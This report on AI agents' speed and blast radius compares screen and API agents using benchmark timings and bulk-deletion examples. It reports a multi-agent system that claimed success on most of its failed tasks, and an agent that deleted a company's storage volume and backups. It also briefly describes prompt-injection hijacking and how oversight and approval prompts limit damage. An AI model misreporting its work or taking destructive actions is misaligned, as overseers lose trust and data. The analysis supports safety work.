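# Action speed, bulk operations and the damage AI agents can do through screens and through APIs

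## What are action rate and blast radius?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents now send email, edit files and update customer records. Much of the software they use has both a graphical interface for people, with windows, menus and buttons, and an application programming interface (API) for other programs, which is a set of structured requests that the software accepts and answers. A *screen-operating agent* reads screenshots, or the structure of a page, and acts by mouse and keyboard. An *API-calling agent* sends the structured requests. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a third route, the command line, where the agent types text commands to the operating system. Commands are similar to API calls in speed, because one line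 of text can do a great deal of work and the agent has no screenshot to interpret.

Agents make mistakes, and attackers can hijack them. A common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a webpage, email or image that the agent reads and then follows as though its user had written them. The harm from a mistake or hijacking depends on how fast the agent works, how much each action changes, what the agent has permission to touch, and how soon somebody stops it.

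### Deleting one customer record

Chargebee is a program that companies use to bill their subscribers. A person can delete a customer by opening the customer's details page and clicking Delete Customer in the Actions panel (Chargebee, *How to delete a customer?*, 2021).

A screen-operating agent follows the same procedure through a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for desktop control by the company's Claude models, describes this loop in detail. The application that hosts the agent captures the screen and sends the image to the model. The model locates the Delete Customer button and returns a request to left-click at its pixel coordinates. The application performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to check whether the record is gone and choose its next action. Finding the customer beforehand might take a click in a search box,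 a typed name and a click on the right result. Each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units in which a model processes text and images) to the model's input.

Claude can also return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a final screenshot, which the application runs in order. Anthropic calls this a batch action. It warns that one batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn, so developers who want a human to confirm consequential steps must put the check before each action in the batch.

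The same deletion takes one request through an API. According to Chargebee's *Delete a customer*, the caller sends a POST request (a standard type of web request) to an address that ends in the customer's identifier and the word "delete". The server returns a customer object, a structured text description of the record. *Delete a customer* from Stripe, a payments company, documents a more explicit reply, which includes a field named "deleted" with the value "true", so an agent can read the outcome without inspecting a screenshot.

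A developer first gives the model a description of the tool, such as a function called delete_customer that takes one customer identifier. The model outputs the function's name and the identifier, the hosting application sends the request to the billing service, and the reply goes back to the model as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts screen control and ordinary API tools under the same scheme. In both, the model outputs a request, the application executes it, and each new decision requires another round trip through the model. Screen control is slower largely because the same result takes more round trips, and in most of them the model has to interpret an image. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the task of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. With credentials and the right endpoint (the address at which an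 API accepts one kind of request), an API agent can create the event in a single call. The screen agent has to open the calendar, navigate to the date, fill in the fields and click to save.

Deleting a customer record in Chargebee has much the same effect through the screen as through the API. Chargebee describes both deletions as irreversible, and both also remove the customer's subscriptions and invoices. If anything, the API deletion is slightly less immediate, because Chargebee schedules the record for deletion and removes it a few minutes later.

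### Rate, size and reach

*Action rate* is the number of actions an agent completes per second. A click that opens a menu and a click that deletes a database each count as one action, so action rate alone is a poor predictor of damage.

Damage also depends on how much each action changes. A *bulk operation* is one action that changes many objects. For example, the payments company Square has separate API requests for "Delete customer" and "Bulk delete customers". Graphical interfaces have bulk operations too. A person who presses "select all" in a mailbox and then Delete performs one, though at a human pace.

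Blast radius also depends on the agent's permissions, no matter how fast it clicks. Chargebee shows the Delete Customer option only to users with the Admin role, so an agent logged in under a lesser role cannot delete any customers on that page, while one logged in as Admin can get to every customer in the account.

*Blast radius* is the most damage one failure can cause, given what the agent can reach and do. In explosives, the term means the distance from a charge within which the explosion does harm. Engineers who run large computer systems borrowed it for the share of a system that one fault or security breach can take down, and they try to shrink that share by dividing the system into isolated parts. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, compares these parts, called cells, to the sections of a ship's hull, which are separated by bulkheads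 so that a flood stays in one section. A failure inside one cell should leave the others running. The messaging company Slack spent a year and a half moving its most critical user-facing services into cells, partly to limit the blast radius of site failures.

Some engineers include time in the term "blast radius". *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Tang, 2024) distinguishes spatial containment, which keeps a failure from spreading, from temporal mitigation, which means recovering quickly. The slides for that talk, hosted by the computing association USENIX, use the phrase "temporal blast radius" and contrast an incident that lasts an hour with one that lasts a minute. This distinction is useful, but for agents it is clearer to give the time its own name. *Stopping time* is the time from an agent's first harmful action until it can do no more. It includes the time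 a person or monitoring program takes to notice that something is wrong and the time it then takes to cut the agent off, for example by ending its session or revoking its credentials. Either part can take longer than the other. For example, a customer may complain within a minute about a vanished account while the only employee who can revoke the agent's access is asleep.

Slowing an agent down doesn't change its blast radius. The Admin agent at one click a minute can still delete every customer if it runs long enough. But a slower agent does less of that damage before the stopping time runs out.

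Writers on AI agents tend to conflate these quantities. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, include a pattern called blast radius control, a set of nested limits that includes a process sandbox (an isolated space for running code), file and network restrictions, API rate limits and budget caps. The sandbox and network restrictions control reach, the rate limits control pace, and the budget caps control a running total. Huang and Zhou describe the whole set as limiting the damage that "any single action" can cause, but one reason they give for it is that actions that are each safe can be harmful together. A limit on single actions would not address that danger. Of the limits they list, the budget cap most plainly does.

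### Model-paced calls and scripted calls

Only some API calls are fast. A *model-paced call* is one the model decides on individually, so the model's thinking time limits how often such calls can come. A *scripted call* comes from a loop or program the agent wrote, which runs without the model deciding anything between calls.

If the model makes one call per decision and needs two seconds for each decision, it makes half a call per second and takes about five and a half hours to delete 10,000 records one by one. If it writes out *k* calls in each response and takes *t* seconds per response, the maximum rate is *k*/*t* calls per second, though *t* increases with *k*. Now suppose the model instead writes a short script that keeps 20 requests in flight at once, and the billing service answers each request in 20 milliseconds. The script deletes 1,000 records per second and finishes the job in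 ten seconds. These figures are invented for illustration, and the next section gives measurements. The conclusion doesn't depend on these particular figures, because an agent using single-record calls can reach hundreds or thousands of changes per second only if code makes the calls without waiting for the model.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets a model call tools from a script it writes. In its example, checking the budgets of 20 employees takes 20 round trips through the model with direct calls. With the feature on, the model writes one Python script that performs all 20 lookups and returns only the employees who overspent. For a loop over *N* items, the number of round trips falls from *N* to one.

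The saving comes with less supervision. While the script runs, intermediate results go to the code and never enter the model's context, the text it can see. If Claude made each deletion itself, it could in principle notice between deletions that the last three customers had all paid their bills and that its filter must be wrong. A script with the wrong filter continues to the end of the list unless its author included a check. Anthropic says scripts are poorly suited to sequences in which each call depends on the model reasoning about the previous result, but deleting every record on a list doesn't fit that description.

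Anthropic's design lets the hosting application intervene at every tool call. The script pauses, the application receives the request with a label showing that code made it, and the script resumes when the application returns a result. The application can count these calls or refuse them. But a loop that an agent runs in a command shell with network access can send requests straight to the service, so only the network's and the service's own limits apply.

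Bulk operations cut across this distinction. A single model-paced call to a bulk-delete endpoint can remove many records with no script at all.

### The claim that slowness protects

Agents have been slow at operating screens, which seems to provide a safety margin. A mistaken or hijacked agent does harm one action at a time, so if each action takes seconds, it can complete only a limited number before someone notices and stops it. By contrast, an agent running a script could finish the whole job before anyone noticed.

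Zhang and colleagues come close to this position when they compare how visible the two kinds of agent are. They write that API agents often work behind the scenes, while a screen agent shows each click and text entry as it happens, so users can observe, intervene or adjust. Their point is about visibility, though, and they count slowness as a drawback. The safety claim depends on both visibility and slowness, because an observer can do little about an agent that clicks too quickly to follow, and slowness doesn't help if nobody is watching.

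The most obvious doubt is whether anyone is watching a slow agent. Anthropic cautions that computer use may be too slow compared with human-directed work and advises developers to pick tasks where speed isn't critical, such as background information gathering and automated software testing. The advice is sensible, but following it means using slow agents for jobs that people start and then leave alone.

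A cap on the number of actions also doesn't limit how much damage the first action can do. In Chargebee, one click on Delete Customer also deletes the customer's subscriptions and invoices. A single model decision can also produce many small actions. Anthropic's keyboard command accepts a repeat count of up to 100, so one decision could remove a hundred items in a program where the Delete key removes the highlighted item and moves to the next.

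Screen agents may also have wider access than API agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that an API's owner can secure each endpoint separately with authentication, access control or a rate limit, while a screen agent may wander into parts of the interface that perform privileged or destructive operations. Gong and colleagues add that agents typically hold permissions comparable to their user's, which violates the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. If they are right, a screen agent may often have a larger blast radius than an API agent, even though it acts more slowly.

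Most of the safeguards that vendors recommend don't depend on the agent being slow. Google attaches a safety decision to the screen actions its Gemini models propose, which can require the user's approval or block the action. OpenAI tells developers to ask for approval before an agent makes changes, and its sample programs stop after a fixed number of steps. An approval prompt that works prevents the harmful action, so nobody has to stop the agent partway through. Gong and colleagues doubt how well prompts work in practice, because people who see too many of them start to approve without reading. If that happens often, a slow agent may still be safer because it gives people extra minutes to stop it.

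Screen operation may not stay slow. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write code to operate the interface, using libraries that move the mouse or drive a browser. A single call can then contain loops and conditional logic, so the script can click repeatedly without waiting for the model between clicks. Anthropic does not let Claude call the company's own screen-control tools from code. But Anthropic's introductory sample request for computer use also gives Claude a command shell, which Anthropic says Claude typically uses alongside the screen. An agent with both can click while that suits the task and then write a script.

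## How fast do agents act through screens and through APIs?

### Tens of minutes per task

Much of the evidence on how fast screen-operating agents work comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktops. Typical tasks include double-spacing two paragraphs in a document and creating a user account, and a program checks the result. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, present what they call the first study of where agents spend their time on such tasks. The paper first circulated in 2025 and covers agents from that year.

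They ran two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 of the tasks and timed each stage. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space the two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a person with basic computer experience less than 30 seconds. Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or over 48 seconds a step, to create a user account that could open only one folder. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long.

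Agent S2 spent most of its time on calls to a large model. Planning the next action took 53% of the time, and reflection, in which the model examines the new screenshot to judge whether the last action worked, took 34%. Mouse and keyboard actions took only 1.6%, and screenshots 1.7%. GTA1 had its model draft several candidate actions at once and then pick one, and those calls took 97% of its time.

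Steps also got slower as a task went on, and late steps took up to three times as long as early ones. The agents sent the history of the task with every request, so the model had more to read each time. They also took too many steps. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the shortest sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks and compared these sequences with the published runs of 16 agents. Even the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

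### About ninety seconds per task

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed a much newer generation of agents and made the timings easier to compare. Research groups had been using different virtual machines, built-in delays and harnesses (the software that connects a model to the desktop). *cua-speedrun* runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine with the same mouse and keyboard interface. It times each run from when the agent receives its instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, excluding desktop setup and scoring. It also records how long the desktop takes to carry out actions and return screenshots, and counts the remaining time, which covers model requests and the agent's own processing, as agent time.

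They used 50 OSWorld tasks to keep the cost down. They first dropped the tasks that depend on live websites, which left 295, and then used an algorithm to pick 50 on which agents' scores follow much the same pattern as on the 295. The subset ranks agents by score almost exactly as the larger set does, but it is less accurate for estimating task time. When the researchers estimated a model's mean task time from a subset chosen without using that model's results, they were off by 31 seconds on average.

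GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting scored 90.8% on these tasks and took 89.5 seconds per task, averaged over five runs. It sent 5.9 batches of actions per task, with 19.1 individual actions in total, such as a click, a key combination or a typed string. That is one batch every 15 seconds and about 0.21 actions a second. The total time has fallen from tens of minutes to a minute and a half, but the model still accounts for most of it, since agent time made up 75.7 of the 89.5 seconds.

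Many current agents are slower than this. Claude Opus 5 at low effort took 86 seconds for a slightly lower score, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model, took 444 seconds at its maximum setting to score about as well as Astra. The slowest of the 56 configurations took over 750 seconds. On OSWorld 2.0, a successor with harder and longer tasks, Astra at high effort averaged 914 seconds and 149 actions per task. That is 0.16 actions a second, not far below its rate on the short tasks.

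An agent that takes longer to finish a task can also perform more actions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 seconds at medium effort. At low effort it wrote fewer tokens but kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It needed 56 model calls, compared with about 33 at medium effort, and performed about 40 actions per task, compared with 31. More of those actions were mistakes, and it scored 34%, compared with 58% at medium effort.

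### Batches and pauses

An agent that batches its actions takes several between screenshots. Aggarwal and colleagues tested how much time this saves by running Astra at its highest effort setting with and without batching. Astra took 127 seconds per task with batching and 183 seconds without it, and got the same score both ways.

The agent that had to look at the screen before each action performed fewer actions than the agent that could batch them, 16.5 compared with 19.9, but needed 16.5 rounds through the model instead of 7.1. Batching raised the action rate from about 0.09 to 0.16 a second. Astra sent its mouse and keyboard commands from a separate machine through a web address, so to enforce the restriction the researchers had to block both batches and consecutive single actions without a screenshot in between.

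Batching doesn't always help. At Kimi K3's "high" setting, batching tool calls raised the time from 305 to 358 seconds and lowered the score by two points. At its maximum setting, batching cut the time from 606 to 444 seconds and raised the score. The Kimi test is a weaker comparison, because even its single tool calls could contain several mouse and keyboard actions. Still, a batch only saves time if the model correctly predicts what the screen will look like when each action runs.

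The software around the model also adds delay. Agents usually wait two to three seconds between sending an action and receiving the next screenshot. In OSWorld's own software, a click takes about 2.5 seconds, including a fixed two-second pause that gives the desktop program time to open a menu or redraw a window.

Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster mode called FastCUA, which returns a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after the action. It keeps an encoded copy of the current screen ready in the background, sends the screenshot in the reply that confirms the action, and keeps the agent and the desktop in the same data-centre region. Astra's mean time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds with FastCUA, although the faster mode might be expected to save it about 12 seconds.

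The screenshots were arriving too early. In one run, Astra opened a Save As dialog and received a screenshot taken before the program had drawn it. Astra requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog. Across all tasks, FastCUA cut the desktop's processing time from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. But the number of batches rose from 5.9 to 8.2, which added 18 seconds of agent time, and Astra also requested about 3.6 seconds more in deliberate waits. Aggarwal and colleagues say a wait of 100 milliseconds would have been enough in the Save As case. They attribute the result to models having no training with desktops that respond at different speeds, which would make the problem temporary if they are right.

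Astra's tasks took longer in the fast mode, but its action rate rose from 0.21 to 0.27 actions a second, although some of the additional actions were waits. At the higher rate, an agent that goes wrong takes more actions before someone stops it.

### Are agents faster than people now?

Astra appears to be faster than people on OSWorld, with a mean of 89.5 seconds per task against a published human median of 111.94 seconds, but the comparison is loose. The human figure covers all 369 tasks and Astra's covers only the selected 50, which could favor either side. A few very long tasks can raise a mean but have little effect on a median, so comparing the two probably makes Astra look slower than it is. On this loose comparison, most agents are still slower than people. Only eight of the 56 configurations have a mean below 112 seconds, and four of those are versions of Astra.

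Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *ComponentBench* that people are still much faster than agents at very short tasks on web pages. Their benchmark has 2,910 of these tasks, each built around one control such as a date picker, a slider or a table filter. People took 4.8 seconds per task on average. The fastest agent took 14.2 seconds on the tasks it solved, 3.7 times as long as people took on the same tasks. The slowest agent took 21.5 times as long as people.

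The length of the tasks probably explains most of the disagreement, though neither group of researchers compares its results with the other's. Astra took about 15 seconds for each round through the model on OSWorld. At that pace it would be slower than a person on a 4.8-second task even if it finished in a single round. On a two-minute task the agent has a chance to catch up, because it can send several actions at a time and type a long text in one go, while a person has to read the instructions and hunt through menus.

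The set-ups also differed in ways that favoured the people in Guan and colleagues' study:

- In three of the four ways of operating the page, the agents could perform only one action per step.
- The models were older. GPT-5.4 was among the strongest on the full set of tasks, and the researchers tried Claude Opus 4.6 only on a harder set, where it took 9.5 times as long as people.
- One person recorded the human times by doing every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter attempt. Two other people later worked at nearly the same speed, so this matters less than the other differences.

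Both results can be true, because a current agent may finish a two-minute job before a person would and still be slower at clicking Delete and then Confirm. That slowness offers little protection if those two clicks are harmful, since the agents in Guan and colleagues' study usually finished such short tasks in well under a minute.

### The same job through both interfaces

Unlike these studies, Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares screens with APIs, using one model and one task. Reflex makes software for building web applications, including a plugin that generates API endpoints from an application's existing functions. The test used that plugin, so the company had an interest in the API agent winning. Reflex has published the code and raw results.

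The application was an administration panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. Each agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark their most recent pending order as delivered. Both agents used Claude Sonnet. One controlled the browser with a tool called browser-use, which took screenshots and clicked. The other used API tools that called the same functions as the buttons on the page.

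Both agents received the same six-sentence instructions. The API agent finished the task in eight calls. The screen agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on because it never scrolled down to the other three. It completed the task after Reflex wrote it a 14-step walkthrough that named the menus, tabs and fields to use.

On average, the screen agent took 53 steps and 1,003 seconds (nearly 17 minutes), while the API agent took 19.7 seconds. These averages come from only three screen runs and five API runs, and the screen runs ranged from 749 to 1,257 seconds. These runs are enough to show a large gap, but the ratio could easily be different with another task or browser tool.

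The gap in task time is about 51 times. The gap in action rate is much smaller. The screen agent took 53 steps in 1,003 seconds, or about 0.05 steps a second. The API agent made 8 calls in 19.7 seconds, or about 0.4 calls a second, which is roughly eight times as fast. The remaining factor is the number of steps, because the screen agent needed 6.6 times as many:

$$\frac{1003}{19.7} \approx \frac{53}{8} \times \frac{0.406}{0.053} \approx 6.6 \times 7.7 \approx 51.$$

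Even the factor of eight may be too high if individual actions, such as clicks, are counted separately. Guan and colleagues used the same browser tool and report that each step can include up to four actions. If every step in Reflex's runs had included four, the screen agent would have performed about 0.21 actions a second, half the rate of the API calls. Reflex doesn't report how many actions the agent performed.

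### Model-paced API calls are slow as well

One API call every two and a half seconds is slow, since the server could answer in a fraction of that time. Most of the delay is again the time the model takes to generate its next action. Reflex also ran the API test with Claude Haiku, a smaller and faster model, which made the same eight calls in 7.7 seconds, or about one a second. Changing only the model made the API agent 2.6 times as fast.

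The table lists the measured rates. They are in different units (steps, batches, actions and calls) and come from different tasks, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Who acts, and how | Amount of work | Time | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 by screen, creating a restricted user account | 50 steps | over 2,400 s | 0.02 steps |
| Claude Sonnet by screen, administration panel | 53 steps | 1,003 s | 0.05 steps |
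| GPT-6 Astra (low) by screen, OSWorld | 5.9 batches with 19.1 actions | 89.5 s | 0.07 batches, 0.21 actions |
| Claude Sonnet by API, administration panel | 8 calls | 19.7 s | 0.41 calls |
| Claude Haiku by API, administration panel | 8 calls | 7.7 s | 1.04 calls |
| A person using single web controls | 2.7 steps | 4.8 s | 0.56 steps |

The person in the last row acts more often than Claude Sonnet does through an API. The person's work was much simpler, but the comparison shows that when a model sets the pace of API calls, they are far slower than people expect software to be.

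An agent deleting 10,000 customer records with one API call per record would take about 6.8 hours at Claude Sonnet's measured pace and about 2.7 hours at Claude Haiku's. If deleting each record on a screen takes four actions (finding the customer, opening the record, clicking Delete and confirming), the same job would take about 52 hours at Astra's 0.21 actions a second. In both cases, someone who checks on the agent once an hour would catch it partway through. Only a script or a bulk operation would finish the job within minutes.

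### Several desktops at once

An ordinary desktop has one mouse pointer and one keyboard focus, so two agents sharing it would disrupt each other. Giving each agent its own virtual desktop avoids this problem. If each agent keeps its usual pace, five agents can perform up to five times as many actions a second as one.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, measured how much of this a real system achieves. They built ParaGUIBench, a set of 233 tasks ranging from web searches to editing batches of files, and an agent called ParaGUI to attempt them. A planning model splits each task into parts and sends them to up to five worker agents. Each worker has its own desktop, and all share a folder. The planner waits for all the workers to return before it sends out the next round.

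Yu and colleagues define the degree of parallelism as

$$P = \frac{\text{steps taken by all the workers}}{\text{steps on the longest path}},$$

where the longest path adds up, round by round, the steps of whichever worker took the most. If only one worker is ever busy, *P* is 1, and if five workers always share the load evenly, it is 5. The average was 82.2 steps over 38.7, or 2.13. Tasks that have to happen in sequence scored 1.09, and web searches did best at 2.78. These figures count steps and leave out the planner's own thinking, so the gain in actual time could be smaller.

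The extra workers did little to shorten the longest path, which was 38.7 steps per task for ParaGUI and 36.7 for a single agent with the same worker model. However, the single agent often gave up early with a wrong answer, and it solved 28% of the tasks against ParaGUI's 46%. With five desktops, ParaGUI took more than twice as many steps in total as the single agent. The total matters more for damage, because all the workers can change things at the same time.

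A mass deletion would probably be easier to divide among workers than the average task, because the records don't depend on each other and a planner could give each worker an equal share. If five workers each matched Astra's pace, the 52-hour job would take about 10 hours. Supervision could get harder with five screens to watch, and a supervisor can't rely on such a system to report its own errors. In 111 of ParaGUI's 125 failures, it reported that it had finished when the result was wrong.

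Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, measured time directly. Their system also has a manager model that divides the work, but this one revises its plan whenever one of up to four agents finishes. On easier tasks from Odysseys, a benchmark of long web-browsing jobs, going from one agent to four cut the median time from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, a speed-up of 3.2 times, close to the maximum of four. However, Koh and colleagues left out inference overhead because it varied with how busy their computers were.

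With everything included, the gains were smaller. The median time fell from 162 to 110 minutes on the full Odysseys set and from 26.6 to 21.4 minutes on OSWorld. On two other web benchmarks, the multi-agent system was about 15 and 16 minutes slower than a single agent, because many of the tasks were sequential and the manager's calls took time. Parallel desktops raise the action rate mainly on work that splits into independent pieces, and slow manager calls can cancel the gain.

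### Replaying a sequence without the model

An agent can also save its steps and run them again. The first time, the model works out how to complete a task on the screen. Software records the clicks and keystrokes, along with the details that change from case to case, such as a customer's name. The next time, the software fills in the new details and repeats the recorded actions without using the model. It can switch back to the model if something unexpected appears.

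Earlier systems do parts of this. Koh and colleagues describe one in which a web agent writes, tests and reuses small programs for things it has learned to do, and another that stores reusable workflows. Guan and colleagues replayed a recorded human attempt at each of their 2,910 tasks in an automated browser to measure how difficult the tasks were. Their pages stayed the same between recording and replay. On a page that has changed, a recorded click can land on the wrong button, so a system should check that it is on the right page before it acts.

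Judging by the OSWorld timings, replaying Astra's 5.9 batches without any agent time could cut the 89.5-second task to about 14 seconds, most of which would be the two-second pauses. The agent would then perform about 1.4 actions a second, more than three times the rate at which Claude Sonnet made API calls. These figures are calculated from averages, and a real system would also spend some time on checks.

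With shorter pauses, replay could go much faster. FastCUA returns a screenshot 28 milliseconds after a click. Adding the 100-millisecond wait that would have been enough for the Save As dialog gives almost eight clicks a second. At that speed, the 40,000 actions needed to delete 10,000 customers would take less than an hour and a half, which is faster than either Claude model managed through the API. The deletions would take longer on a web page that has to wait for a distant server. But an agent using a screen isn't limited to one action every few seconds when a model no longer has to choose each action. As with any script, there would also be no chance to catch a mistake between actions.

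### Which delays come from the screen?

Reflex argues that the screen is the main problem because the interface determines how many steps an agent must take. It expects better models to make each step cheaper but not to reduce the number of steps.

The OSWorld results don't fit that claim well. On the same 50 tasks and desktop software, Astra at low effort needed 5.9 batches per task, Claude Opus 5 needed 14.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 16.6, although their scores were within four points. Reflex's own screen agent took from 43 to 68 steps on the same task with the same instructions. The agents that Abhyankar and colleagues studied took several times as many steps as the task required. A better model can avoid those extra steps, and batching can combine many of the rest.

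Some steps come from the interface, and a better model can't remove them. An agent has to wait for a page to display search results before it can pick the right one, and if the results fill four pages, it has to visit them one by one. The API in Reflex's test returned the full list in a single reply, which is why the agent didn't miss the three reviews at the bottom. So screen agents will probably keep needing more rounds than API agents on jobs that involve searching through many records, even if the difference falls well below 6.6 times.

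The model accounts for most of the time per step. In Astra's OSWorld runs, the desktop took about 14 of the 89.5 seconds, and nearly 12 of those were probably fixed pauses. The clicks, typing and image handling took a second or two. Programs usually need much less than two seconds to redraw, so the developers of these test systems could shorten the pauses once models learn to cope with faster screens.

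A screen can still make the model itself slower, because it has more to read and work out. Per step, Claude Sonnet read about seven times as much text and image data in Reflex's screen test as in the API test, and wrote about 716 tokens rather than 117. Models produce output one token after another, so this sixfold difference in writing could account for much of the eightfold difference in speed. Astra wrote only about 270 tokens per batch on OSWorld, so an agent can work on a screen without writing as much, although the tasks were different. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise found that the fastest successful agents saved time by writing fewer tokens, not by producing each token faster.

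Hardware also affects speed. The single agent that Koh and colleagues tested on OSWorld in 2026 took a median of 26.6 minutes per task, about as slow as the previous year's agents. It ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model that they hosted themselves, with several tasks sharing two graphics processors. People who run such models on modest hardware will have slow screen agents for some time.

The interface therefore adds a short wait for the screen to change and some extra rounds to find things. Most of the remaining time depends on the model, its settings, the harness and the hardware, which can all change while the software the agent operates stays the same. A company that expects its screen agent to take two days to delete 10,000 customer records should measure the agent's speed again after every model update.

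## How much can one action change?

The estimates of 52 hours by screen and 6.8 hours by API are for an agent that deletes 10,000 customers one at a time. Both interfaces also have controls that change many objects at once. With these, an agent can finish the job in a few actions. If an agent completes *r* actions a second and each changes *s* objects, it changes *rs* objects a second. In Reflex's test, *r* was about eight times as high through the API as on the screen, while *s* can range from one to millions.

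### Batches that list every object

Amazon S3 is a service for storing files, which it calls objects. According to AWS's *DeleteObjects*, one request can name up to 1,000 objects to delete. S3 tries to delete each one and reports the results, or only the errors if the caller asks for quiet mode. S3 reports an object as deleted even if it couldn't find it, so a reply without errors doesn't prove that the list was right.

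Gmail's batchDelete takes a list of message IDs and returns an empty reply. Google's *Method* page for it gives no maximum number of IDs. *Gmail API batchDelete*, Muhammad's guide for developers who use the email company Nylas's tools, puts the maximum at 1,000 and cites Google's documentation for its Python software. But in the copy of that documentation in Debian's *File* listing, the limit of 1,000 applies to batchModify, which changes the labels on messages. The limit for batchDelete may well be the same, but Google confirms it only for batchModify.

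Muhammad also warns that batchDelete erases messages permanently. This is plausible, because Google describes the single-message version as permanent and recommends moving messages to the trash instead. An agent may not get this warning. Glama's directory of tools for agents lists *batch_delete_messages*, which passes a list of IDs straight to batchDelete. The tool's description for the model is just "Delete multiple messages", and its input is a list of text strings with no stated maximum.

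A model that calls such a tool directly has to write out every ID. If each ID takes ten tokens, Claude Sonnet would need about three and a half minutes to write 1,000 IDs at the speed it reached in Reflex's API test, about 48 tokens a second. Deleting the messages with separate calls would take about 41 minutes. A script can copy the IDs from the search results into the delete request, so the model doesn't have to write them. Muhammad's sample script does this, and for 25,000 messages it needs 50 requests to collect the IDs and 25 to delete the messages.

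### Deleting whatever matches a condition

Database commands can select records by a condition, so a command can be short no matter how many records it affects. The manual for the database program PostgreSQL, in a copy hosted by Crunchy Data, has an example that deletes every film except the musicals:

`DELETE FROM films WHERE kind <> 'Musical';`

A `DELETE` command without a `WHERE` clause deletes every row and leaves an empty table, according to PostgreSQL's *DELETE* page. One such command, `DELETE FROM films;`, is 18 characters long. An incorrect condition can do nearly as much damage as a missing one. In Muhammad's example, a person who means to delete mail older than a year types "1d" instead of "1y" and matches all mail older than a day.

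Gmail has a similar on-screen control. Ticking the box above a list of search results selects the conversations on the current page, usually 50. Gmail then offers a link, "Select all conversations that match this search", which extends the selection to every result. An agent would need about seven actions to enter the search, select everything, click Delete and confirm. At GPT-6 Astra's measured rate of 0.21 actions a second, this would take about 33 seconds.

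The screen agent could therefore put 25,000 messages in the trash much faster than an API agent that writes out their IDs. At ten tokens per ID, Claude Sonnet would spend almost an hour and a half writing them. Even the script might not be faster than the screen agent, because its 75 requests would take about 38 seconds at half a second each, plus the time the model needed to write the script. Gmail may need time to process the screen agent's request, but the agent doesn't have to do anything more.

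### Jobs that continue without the agent

Companies keep customer records in Salesforce. Its Bulk API accepts work as a *job*, which Salesforce processes later on its own servers. The caller chooses an operation, such as update or delete, and supplies a CSV file (a spreadsheet saved as plain text), as Salesforce's *Create a Job* describes. According to *Understanding Bulk API 2.0 Ingest*, the service splits the file into batches of 10,000 records and can process up to 150 million records a day.

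An older edition of Salesforce's *Limits* caps a job's data at 150 MB, so a file of only 18-character record IDs could list almost eight million records. A caller can create a job and supply its data in the same request if the data is no longer than 100,000 characters, so a single request could delete about 5,000 records.

Ending the agent's session doesn't stop a job that Salesforce has already accepted. The job's creator or a user with the "Manage Data Integrations" permission has to abort it. A large job takes time to run, so they may be able to abort it partway through if they know about it. Salesforce retries a failing batch up to 20 times. If the job still fails, Salesforce doesn't reverse the changes the job has already made.

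Salesforce offers two kinds of deletion through this API. An ordinary delete sends records to a recycle bin, and users can retrieve them until they empty it, according to *Hard Deletes with Bulk API Targets*, Informatica's manual for a product that moves data in and out of Salesforce. A hardDelete skips the recycle bin. Salesforce turns off the permission for it by default, and an administrator has to enable it. Both kinds of deletion can run on the same file of records, so a limit on the number of deletions would treat them alike.

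### Containers and their contents

A request to delete one container, such as a directory, can remove thousands of objects. For example, Alibaba Cloud's file-storage service has an API operation that permanently deletes a directory from the recycle bin, along with all the files in it and its subdirectories. The request looks the same regardless of how many files the directory holds.

One action can also delete a storage volume, project or account along with everything in it. A volume is a virtual disk, and a cloud project can contain servers, databases and the credentials that other programs use to reach them. Deletion is especially dangerous when the backups are stored in the same place. PocketOS, a software company, lost its backups this way when an agent deleted a storage volume with an API call.

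A database designer can also add a rule called ON DELETE CASCADE, which makes the database delete a customer's orders along with the customer, much as Chargebee deletes a customer's invoices. An agent's command to delete a customer mentions only the customers table, so the agent has to look up such rules first to know the command's full effect.

Some services won't delete a container that still has data in it. In Amazon S3, for example, the caller has to empty a bucket before deleting it. This protects against a mistaken request to delete the bucket, but an agent trying to finish its task can empty it with DeleteObjects, which removes up to 1,000 objects per request.

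On a screen, for example, an agent can remove everything in a top-level folder by clicking on the folder once and pressing Delete. The files usually go to the trash. If a team shares the folder through a cloud drive, the files also disappear from the other members' computers.

### Bulk edits, imports and mailing lists

Administrators often manage hundreds of accounts, so their software has many bulk controls. In Google's administration console for businesses, an administrator can select many users and suspend them together, or change a setting for everyone in an organisational unit, such as a department. One click on a setting may affect more people than any of the console's obvious delete buttons.

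Many consoles also let an administrator upload a CSV file with one row per user or product, then create or update a record for each row. Suppose an agent sorts the column of email addresses but not the names next to it. The import then puts the wrong address on nearly every record. This can be harder to repair than a mass deletion, because a recycle bin keeps deleted records but usually not the old values of records that still exist. The company would need a change history or a copy of the data from before the import.

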